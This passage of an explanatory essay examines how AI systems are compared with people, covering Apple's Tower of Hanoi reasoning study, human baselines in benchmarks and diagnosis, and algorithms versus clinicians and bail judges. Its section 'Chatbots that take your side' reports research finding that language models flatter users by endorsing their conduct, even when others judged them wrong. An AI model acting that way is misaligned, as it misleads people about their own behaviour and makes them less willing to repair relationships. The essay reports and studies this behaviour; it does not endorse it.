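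- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
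- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order.

The reasoning models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller related model. The researchers also ran versions of Claude and DeepSeek without extended reasoning. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a program checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both kinds scored about zero. The breakdown in the Tower of Hanoi began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing it mostly came at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Yet Claude almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31. Near the breaking point the models wrote less working, though they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution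 method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Critics offered a duller explanation for the Hanoi results, which is that the solutions are very long. To move a stack of n disks, you first move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. A single wrong move spoils the solution. If a solver gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

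| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 8% | about 1 in 29,000 |

A solver that gets 99 of every 100 moves right has some grasp of the puzzle, but it would almost always fail with eight disks. So a score near zero doesn't by itself show that the model has no grasp of the puzzle.

This arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. Marcus, reading Apple's graphs, put Claude's success rate at a little under 80 percent with seven disks and almost zero with eight. If Claude made independent errors at a steady rate, it would still have succeeded about 60 percent of the time with eight disks, because the solution is only about twice as long. A steady error rate also means that the number of disks shouldn't affect where the first error falls. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around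 move 40 with eight disks, while Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

A language model normally chooses each fragment of text partly at random, which could cause slips. To test this, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable fragment. It then failed at eight disks. With the random choice restored, it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks. Random choice therefore did not cause the failures, though a program can make occasional slips without randomness.

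*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that models fail at long tasks because small random errors build up. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) The researchers kept the tower at ten disks and varied how many moves the model had to list. They supplied the method and shuffled the disks' labels so that the model could not rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve they expected from such errors, which they took as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

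The test itself was also partly flawed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, criticized Apple for not checking whether its puzzles were solvable. River Crossing with six or more pairs is impossible if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, whose solutions might not fit in a model's output. But the models broke down at much smaller sizes, so these flaws do not explain the experiment's main result.

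An outside researcher who repeated the Hanoi test found another reason for the shrinking effort. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would state that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct method, and then print a wrong list of moves without working through them. It failed to do what the prompt asked, but this is poor evidence that it could not work out how to solve the puzzle. Many people asked to write out the 511 moves that nine disks require would also look for a shortcut.

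The same researcher noticed, in Apple's favour, that the models seemed to do much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". The logic is the same under any name, so a traditional name should help only a model that partly remembers a published solution.

### "Humans fail too", and Marcus's answers

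Many people defended the models by pointing out that humans have trouble with such puzzles too. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, calls this a weakness in Apple's argument, even though he found the paper "pretty devastating" for language models. He concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He gives no figures, and sliding wooden disks between pegs is easier than typing 255 moves from memory, so a proper comparison would have to specify which task people and models each do.

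Apple did not argue that anything able to reason would solve eight disks, a claim the concession would refute. Iman Mirzadeh, who shared the lead on the Apple paper, told Marcus that the team was not claiming that models lack intelligence because they have limits and humans have none. He pointed to the experiment in which the models were given the method and still failed. He also thought the models' written working showed a process that was "not logical and intelligent".

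The first of these points assumes that a system that can reason would improve once it had the method, but this premise has human counterexamples too. Someone who already knows long multiplication gains nothing from a reminder of the method, and may still slip when multiplying two 20-digit numbers. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models very probably knew the method already. Shojaee and colleagues anticipate this objection and report the same result for Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. Checker Jumping is a better test of whether instructions help, but it still doesn't distinguish failing to understand a method from slipping while carrying it out many times.

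Mirzadeh's second point is harder for a defender to answer with human examples, because it concerns how the models arrive at their answers. Apple's evidence is that the models are inconsistent, so the complaint is not just that their process is unlike a person's, which would be mechanistic chauvinism. On easy puzzles they often found the right solution and then went on exploring wrong ones, and on hard puzzles they often stuck with an early mistake. A system with one general method for the Tower of Hanoi should not do worse over the first 50 moves because the tower is taller. People are inconsistent too, and we don't usually conclude that they never reason. The inconsistency is better evidence that the models were not using a general method on these puzzles than that they cannot reason about anything.

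The first of Marcus's three answers to the defence is that we build machines to do what we cannot. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he observes that cars have more stamina than people and that calculators don't make arithmetical errors. Existing programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had one that did so in 1957. Marcus wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, to combine human adaptiveness with a computer's reliability.

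This is reasonable as a statement of what to build, but it replaces the question of whether the models can reason with the question of whether they are good enough. A calculator does arithmetic without mistakes, and nobody thinks that means it can reason. If reasoning required executing 255 moves flawlessly, most people could not reason, and Marcus doesn't believe that.

Language models can also write a short program that solves the puzzle. Marcus accepts this and counts it as a win for systems that combine neural networks with conventional code, which he has long recommended. He compares a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam meant to test the student's understanding. The comparison is fair if the student downloads the software, but a student who writes it from scratch has shown a good understanding of the method. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi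 are all over the web, so we cannot tell from this puzzle which kind of student the model resembles. A newly invented puzzle would be more informative.

His second answer is that it is a "bait and switch" to promise AGI that will revolutionise the world and then ask for credit because humans make errors too. This is a good reply to a company that has said both things, but it doesn't work against someone who never made the promise and only denies that the Apple results show an inability to reason.

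The third answer does address the counterexample. Marcus writes that people often fail these puzzles because they run out of memory, and that a language model with gigabytes of memory "shouldn't have the same excuse". If he is right, people and models make different kinds of mistakes, and the human failure is not a true counterexample. But storage is probably the wrong thing to compare. A model's gigabytes mostly hold what it learned in training, and they don't guarantee that it will use the right part of a long text. Language models become less reliable as the text gets longer. So a model may fail because it has difficulty with long text rather than because it cannot reason, and researchers can test this by shortening the text.

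### A million moves

In November 2025 a team at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin reported such a test. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small language model without the special training of a reasoning model.

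MAKER asks the model for one move at a time instead of a long list. Each request contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these often went with muddled reasoning. Then it passes the winning position on to the next request.

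Voting makes an enormous difference. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The probability that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p at 99 percent and k at 3, the system gets about one move in a million wrong. The chance of a perfect eight-disk run rises from 8 percent to more than 99.9 percent. With p at 99.9 percent, even the million-move run succeeds about 999 times in 1,000. The formula assumes that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely. That was only roughly true in practice, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

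Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, so the number of disks alone cannot explain the collapse that Apple found. The collapse appears when a single model has to produce the whole solution in one go.

MAKER had a lot of help, though. The researchers supplied the strategy and split the job into single moves, and ordinary software counted the votes and tracked the position. The researchers did this to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. Their strategy was the one language models suggested most often when they weren't given any, which is some evidence that the models could have come up with it themselves. Marcus could point out that MAKER is another combination of a neural network and conventional code. Meyerson and colleagues leave it to philosophers to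 decide whether this is really thinking.

By late 2026 AI systems had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That is much better evidence of reasoning than people failing at the Tower of Hanoi, because there were no existing proofs to look up. The proofs came from newer systems than the ones Apple tested, so they don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason in 2025. Still, if the barriers Shojaee and colleagues suspected were real, they did not hold AI back for long.

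The counterexample reading could not have produced a result like that. A doorstop also fails the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, so sharing this failure with people doesn't show that a machine shares their ability. Buckner says his rebuttal of the critics is not meant to establish that neural networks are intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf add that success needs the same scrutiny as failure, because a student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject.

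The reading also doesn't settle whether to rely on the machine. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of single moves right, and we agree that it understands the puzzle and that its mistakes are slips. Without voting or checks, its complete eight-disk solutions will still be wrong about 12 times out of 13.

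## Which people, doing what, under which conditions?

A single counterexample, even a five-year-old, can refute a universal claim, but showing that people do no better than a machine requires a human baseline. Researchers have to decide whom to test, what help to give them and how to score them, and each decision can change which side scores higher.

### One machine score and several human ones

Suppose a company has 100 old contracts and wants to know which ones let a supplier raise its prices. An AI system sorts the contracts and gets 85 right. The company's office workers average 75 on the same job, and lawyers who specialise in contracts average 92. At the lawyers' firm, a second lawyer then checks each list and typically catches six of the eight mistakes without adding any.

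| Who sorts the contracts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker (average) | 75 | 25 |
| AI system | 85 | 15 |
| Contract lawyer (average) | 92 | 8 |
| Contract lawyer, with a second lawyer checking | 98 | 2 |

The system makes far fewer mistakes than the office workers, nearly twice as many as a lawyer, and more than seven times as many as the firm. Someone could use the same figure of 85 to advertise that the system "outperforms humans" or to complain that it is "much worse than humans".

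In the last row, a second lawyer checked the first lawyer's work, but no one checked the system's. If she also reviewed the system's list and caught three-quarters of its mistakes, only about four would remain. She might catch fewer, because she knows her colleagues' kinds of mistakes better than the system's. The company would have to test this.

The method of scoring matters too. Suppose the lawyers' average comes from five people who scored 96, 95, 94, 93 and 82. Their mean is 92, their median is 94, and their best score is 96. The system beat one of the five. A more generous method credits "lawyers" with a contract if at least one of the five got it right. All five would rarely miss the same contract, so lawyers might score 100, although none of them scored above 96.

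*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* mentions a study of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which online workers averaged 64 percent on one group of puzzles. Yet 99 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried them. The average is what to expect from a single worker, while the higher figure shows that the puzzles are within human reach. Anyone comparing a machine with "humans" should say which figure they are using.

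### What researchers leave out

The conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. The office workers would probably have done better with a one-page guide to price clauses or a bonus for each right answer, and worse with a half-hour deadline.

Researchers have often failed to report such details. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined some well-known claims that machines had overtaken people. For parts of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, they could not find out how many people the human score was based on or how those people were recruited. When Kaiming He and colleagues announced in 2015 that their image classifier surpassed human performance, they were comparing it with one person.

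Cowley and colleagues recommend allowing for the differences between human and machine minds, giving both sides the same trials, and following standard practice in psychology experiments. They applied these recommendations to a test of learning from few examples. People saw five classes of object with five examples of each, then a single example of a new class, and had to sort further objects into the six classes. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, because people would have recognised ordinary things from experience. Blurred reminders stayed on the screen so that poor memory would not lower scores. The 134 participants were online workers paid about $15 an hour, and some trials served only to catch inattention.

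On the hard trials, the machine beat people on the classes with five examples, by 79.6 percent to 71.9. On the new class it got 36.7 percent and people got 70.4. A researcher who had tested only the first kind of trial could have announced that the machine was better at recognising objects. (Cowley and colleagues blame its collapse on the way it handled classes with unequal numbers of examples, which a better design might fix.)

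The most detailed list of what to disclose comes from safety testing. AI companies publish reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and often compare the models with experts. In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for these reports. A developer that uses a human baseline should state:

- how many people took part, what qualified them, and how the developer found them
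- how they scored, with a measure of uncertainty, and how their test differed from the model's
- how much time they had and actually used, what resources they could consult, and what motivated them to try hard

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other point of comparison.

The measure of uncertainty is easy to overlook. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented sample answer in which 15 experts average 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. A model that scored 66 would beat that average, but 15 experts are too few to show that it is better than experts in general.

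McCaslin and colleagues also warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline. In a safety report, that makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while in an advertisement it would make the model look more capable. A developer's temptation to give participants too little support therefore depends on what it is trying to show.

The standard covers only what developers report, so a company could follow it fully and still run a poor comparison, but readers could at least see that it was poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

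### The answer key and the name on the test

Even a careful sample of people can get a misleading score if the answer key is bad. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. They gave the questions to 117 people, who on average agreed with the single official answer only 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

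One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people on average rated its supportiveness 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, which seems reasonable. A machine that scored 90 percent on the same test would have beaten people only at predicting the benchmark makers' judgments. A defender of AI who saw only the scores might instead conclude that people are bad at recognising support.

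Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which involves similar answers, doubts and mistakes. They would compare a machine with the whole spread of people's responses on questions of humour or tact, which may have no correct answer. They don't recommend this for mathematics, where copying human mistakes would be a defect.

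A benchmark can also have a perfectly good answer key and still not measure what its name suggests. In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, on the strength of scores in reading comprehension, image classification and the like. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *“AI now beats humans at basic tasks”: Really?*, replied that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. She gave four reasons:

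- The questions and answers may have been in the system's training data.
- The system may have trained on very similar questions and be reusing patterns from them.
- It may have found a shortcut. One system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs was relying partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, which was more common beside malignant growths.
- A good score may not predict good work outside the test, as it tends to for people.

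The last reason applies even to an honest success. Someone who does well on a reading test can usually also follow a lease or a recipe, because in people these skills tend to go together. Researchers have to check whether they also go together in a machine. Mitchell's warning thus limits what we can infer from a success, much as the distinction between competence and performance limits what we can infer from a failure.

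The same caution applies to human scores. If people average 70 percent on a benchmark called "social reasoning", a defender of AI can't infer that people get three in ten social situations wrong.

### Doctors without their books

In 2025 Microsoft's researchers reported that an AI system had diagnosed difficult cases correctly four times as often as experienced doctors. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), they turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies each finding only on request. Microsoft's system has another language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading theory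 while another watches the cost.

The researchers recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9 percent. The best of them got 41 percent. The system got about 80 percent while spending less on tests, and 85.5 percent when the researchers set it up for accuracy alone. (The system's figures cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the recent ones, so the mismatch doesn't explain the gap.)

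All 21 doctors were generalists: 17 worked in primary care and four in hospitals. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. In ordinary practice, a family doctor with a baffling case looks things up, asks a colleague, or refers the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call their human figure a first approximation.

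The researchers had a good reason to ban searching, since the published cases are online and a doctor could have found the answers. That reason doesn't cover textbooks. They could have supplied a medical reference library without the journal's cases, which would have kept the answers hidden and come closer to a doctor's normal working day. They also said they wanted to measure doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". But the rules, though nominally the same for both, restricted the doctors more, because they had to work without their books while the language model kept what it had learned from medical writing.

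Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The choice greatly affects the result, because the correct answers came from published cases that hospital teams had eventually solved. A team with specialists, laboratories and enough time would automatically score 100 percent. That isn't a fair baseline either, since a journal is unlikely to choose cases that nobody solved.

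The experiment is good evidence that the system beats a generalist working alone from memory on rare and difficult cases. The gap is so large that a few textbooks might well not have closed it, though nobody has shown that. The researchers suggest that the system could help in remote clinics, where a generalist may be the only doctor, but even there the doctor usually has a phone and so doesn't have to work alone from memory. All the patients in the exercise were ill, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

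### How people got 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles, consists of 135 simple video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at the launch in March 2026, people could solve 100 percent of the games, while the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

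These two percentages are on different scales. To get the human figure, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the rest. So "humans can solve 100 percent" reflects how the foundation chose the games, and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

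ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. In total, people completely solved a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. The other 110 games, which ARC Prize keeps private for testing AI systems, are harder for both people and machines.

A machine's score depends on how efficiently it plays. For each level the machine completes, the foundation takes the median number of moves among people who finished that level, divides it by the machine's number, and squares the result. If the median is 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. People who gave up don't count toward the median. The foundation first used the second-best player's number, but a single lucky choice could then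 determine the standard. To reach 100 percent, a machine has to complete every level and generally use about as few moves as a typical successful player.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games by that method, not 100 percent. A better headline in March would have been "people about 48 percent, the best models under 1". The gap is still huge, so the foundation's main point about the models of the time still holds.

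The models' conditions also mattered. The foundation connected every model to the games through the same simple software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed two settings so that its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent.

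The foundation then began reporting scores for two setups. On the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and on the adapted one its reasoning carries over too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only on the adapted setup. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard one.

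The foundation kept the standard setup plain because it wants to know how a model copes with a new problem without help designed for that problem, just as its human testers had no preparation. When researchers built special software around Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score on one game rose from zero to 97.1 percent, but its score on another stayed at zero. The software improved its play on particular games without making it better at new ones.

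OpenAI's two settings are different, because the company uses them in its ordinary products and did not write them for these games. Human testers also did not have to forget their reasoning after each move. The adapted setup is therefore the closer match for a comparison with people. But the choice of setup no longer determines whether the model outscores the average tester. Even GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent on the harder private games is above the average tester's estimated score on the easier ones.

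The choice of setup affects how large the machines' progress looks. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

The benchmark also illustrates Mitchell's point about names, since its title includes "AGI". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success impressive but not proof of AGI, despite the benchmark's name. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

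### Chatbots that take your side

Measurements of people have so far supported critics who complain that chatbots flatter their users, rather than defenders who might reply that friends do too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice and counted how often the answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done. The people in their comparison did so 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was on average 47 percent higher.

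The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts on which the forum had voted against the writer. In 51 percent of cases, the models still said the writer was not at fault.

The human rate in this second test is 0 percent only because the researchers picked posts where the vote went against the writer. Some individual readers may well have taken the writer's side and been outvoted. The 51 percent measures how often the models contradict a clear majority, which is bad enough, but it doesn't measure how much more lenient they are than one ordinary person.

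The 39 percent has a similar weakness because it comes from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit answers. Editors or readers selected this advice, and the people who wrote it were strangers with nothing to lose by being frank. Your best friend might endorse your conduct much more often. Cheng and colleagues say they wanted to describe how common the behaviour is, not define how a model should behave, and that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

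So a defender could fairly ask that chatbots be compared with friends. That would be the right comparison for someone who now takes their quarrels to a chatbot instead of a friend. But people often ask for advice because they want an outside opinion, and for them an advice columnist is the better standard.

The rest of the study doesn't depend on a human baseline. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering version of a chatbot or one made not to flatter. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and trusted it more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem.

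Even if friends flatter just as much, the flattering chatbot still had these effects. People also don't have to choose between that chatbot and their friends, because the researchers built a less flattering chatbot for the experiment.

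## When does a comparison with people decide whether to use a system?

Suppose a clinic gets more messages from patients than its doctors can read at once, so somebody has to pick out the urgent ones. A company offers an AI system for the job. When the manager objects that the system sometimes marks an urgent message as routine, the company's salesman answers that nurses do too. On the choice reading, this can be a perfectly good argument, but only if four things are true:

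- Nurses would do the sorting if the clinic turned the system down.
- The nurses and the system would be doing the same job, on the same kind of messages.
- The nurses' mistakes do at least as much harm in total as the system's.
- The clinic has no third option that is better than both.

### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical methods long before AI systems were on sale. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts of the case, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the facts into a prediction.

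Grove and Meehl (1996) describe several of the early studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess tried to predict which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would do well on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists who also judged the prisoners were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula using only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

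Meehl found about 20 such studies, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. (He had counted one as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were faulty and it should have been a tie.) By 1996 Grove had collected 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 64 of them, about equally accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10 percent.

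These are unusually fair comparisons. The clinicians and the formula made predictions about the same people, and Grove left out studies in which the clinicians could skip the hard cases. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

Many clinicians were unconvinced, and Grove and Meehl answer their objections. One was that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician treats a unique person. They reply with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works and whose doctor answers, "Do you want to be a mere statistic?" The patient would be right to insist on the figures. Grove and Meehl do admit a real difficulty, because a patient belongs to many groups with different success rates and somebody has to choose which group to use.

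Clinicians also objected that the published results did not apply to them in particular. Grove and Meehl called this narcissism, unless the clinician had kept a record of his own predictions and could show that he was a rare exception. They suggested that clinicians who worried that a formula from elsewhere might not suit their patients try it on a few hundred cases and count how often it was right. They were also unimpressed by the complaint about cost, since Meehl had once calculated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

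Some clinicians said there was nothing to argue about because they used both formulas and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. They are right about the final decision, but people and formulas can still share the work that leads up to it. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale added up 30 ratings, many of which were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. The scale correctly identified 85 percent of the patients who failed to improve, against 49 percent for the psychiatrists' overall judgement. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things about their patients but were not good at combining them.

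This research is a strong reason not to assume an expert would do better than a machine. It does not show that a language model would do better than an expert, since the winning methods were mostly simple formulas that always give the same answer to the same facts. The studies also compared accuracy, which does not measure the harm errors cause, and a wrong prediction about a violent prisoner may do far more damage than one about a student's grades.

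### Judges and the people they jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on predicting what the defendant would do if released, so an algorithm seems well suited to it. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and asked whether it would have made better decisions than the judges.

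Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed. His record may look harmless, but the judge may have seen something in court that isn't in the record. If judges often notice such things, jailed defendants are more dangerous than released ones with the same record, and the algorithm's advice to release them is riskier than their records suggest.

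Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem because chance largely determined which judge heard which case, so lenient and strict judges had similar caseloads. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can have the algorithm pick ten it would have jailed and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, it has chosen better than the strict judge, and the researchers never had to guess what any jailed defendant would have done.

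The researchers estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk New York law told judges to consider. The simulation behind these estimates has the algorithm release some people whom judges had jailed, so here the researchers did have to estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

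A judge may also jail a defendant who is unlikely to miss a court date out of worry about violence, and it would be unfair to count that as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. If the algorithm would have done better on all of these goals, it is hard to argue that the judges were sacrificing accuracy for one of them.

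The simulation lets the algorithm decide, whereas courts usually show a risk score to a judge, who is free to ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. In those cases, 90 percent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. So a court can have a good algorithm and still benefit little from it. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such tools and concluded that they have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

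### Fewer errors and more harm

The clinic manager runs a test that compares how often the system and the nurses put messages in the wrong pile, and what happens to the patients when they do. The system misplaces 4 percent of messages and the nurses 6 percent, which seems to support the salesman. But the system's mistakes prolong the patient's illness by 10 days on average, compared with 5 for the nurses' mistakes, because the system tends to miss serious cases that patients describe casually.

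| Who sorts the messages | Error rate | Average harm per error | Expected harm per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 4% | 10 days | 0.40 days |
| Nurses | 6% | 5 days | 0.30 days |

She calculates the last column by multiplying the error rate by the average harm per error. For every 100 messages, the system's errors cause patients 40 days of illness and the nurses' errors cause 30. The system makes a third fewer errors but does a third more harm. To match the nurses, it would have to reduce its error rate to 3 percent or the average harm of its errors to 7.5 days.

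Days of illness are fairly easy to add up. Mistakes about bail are harder to add up because the two kinds hurt different people. A judge who is too lenient may put a future victim at risk, while one who is too strict may jail someone who would have come back to court without trouble. Two people can agree on how often each mistake happens and still disagree about which method is better.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, measured how much this matters using interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to be released, and release on a signature. In a random half of cases, they saw a recommendation based on a risk score, which a fixed formula calculates from the defendant's age and criminal history.

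Because the cases were randomised, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave if released on a signature. If fewer of these people were released in one half, the judges must have set cash bail for more of them. The researchers could therefore compare the judges' mistakes with and without the score, even though they didn't know what any particular person on cash bail would have done. The score never decided a case alone, so they could only work out a range for the mistakes it would have made.

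Seeing the score did not make the judges noticeably more accurate, and following the score alone would have been harsher. In cases decided without the score, judges imposed cash bail on 25 percent of defendants, while the score recommended it for 36 percent. The additional bail would mostly have been needless. A large language model that the researchers tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judges.

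They then varied how bad a needless bail was assumed to be compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better than the score if a needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For new violent crimes, the judges were clearly better if it was at least 0.35 times as bad. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better. The researchers tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

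This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a more flexible algorithm from a huge number of New York cases and tested it in a simulation. The Wisconsin score is a simple formula brought in from outside. A county that bought such a score because "algorithms beat judges" would have relied on evidence about a different algorithm. The clinic's manager should be just as wary if the salesman's figures come from another product.

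### The options nobody mentioned

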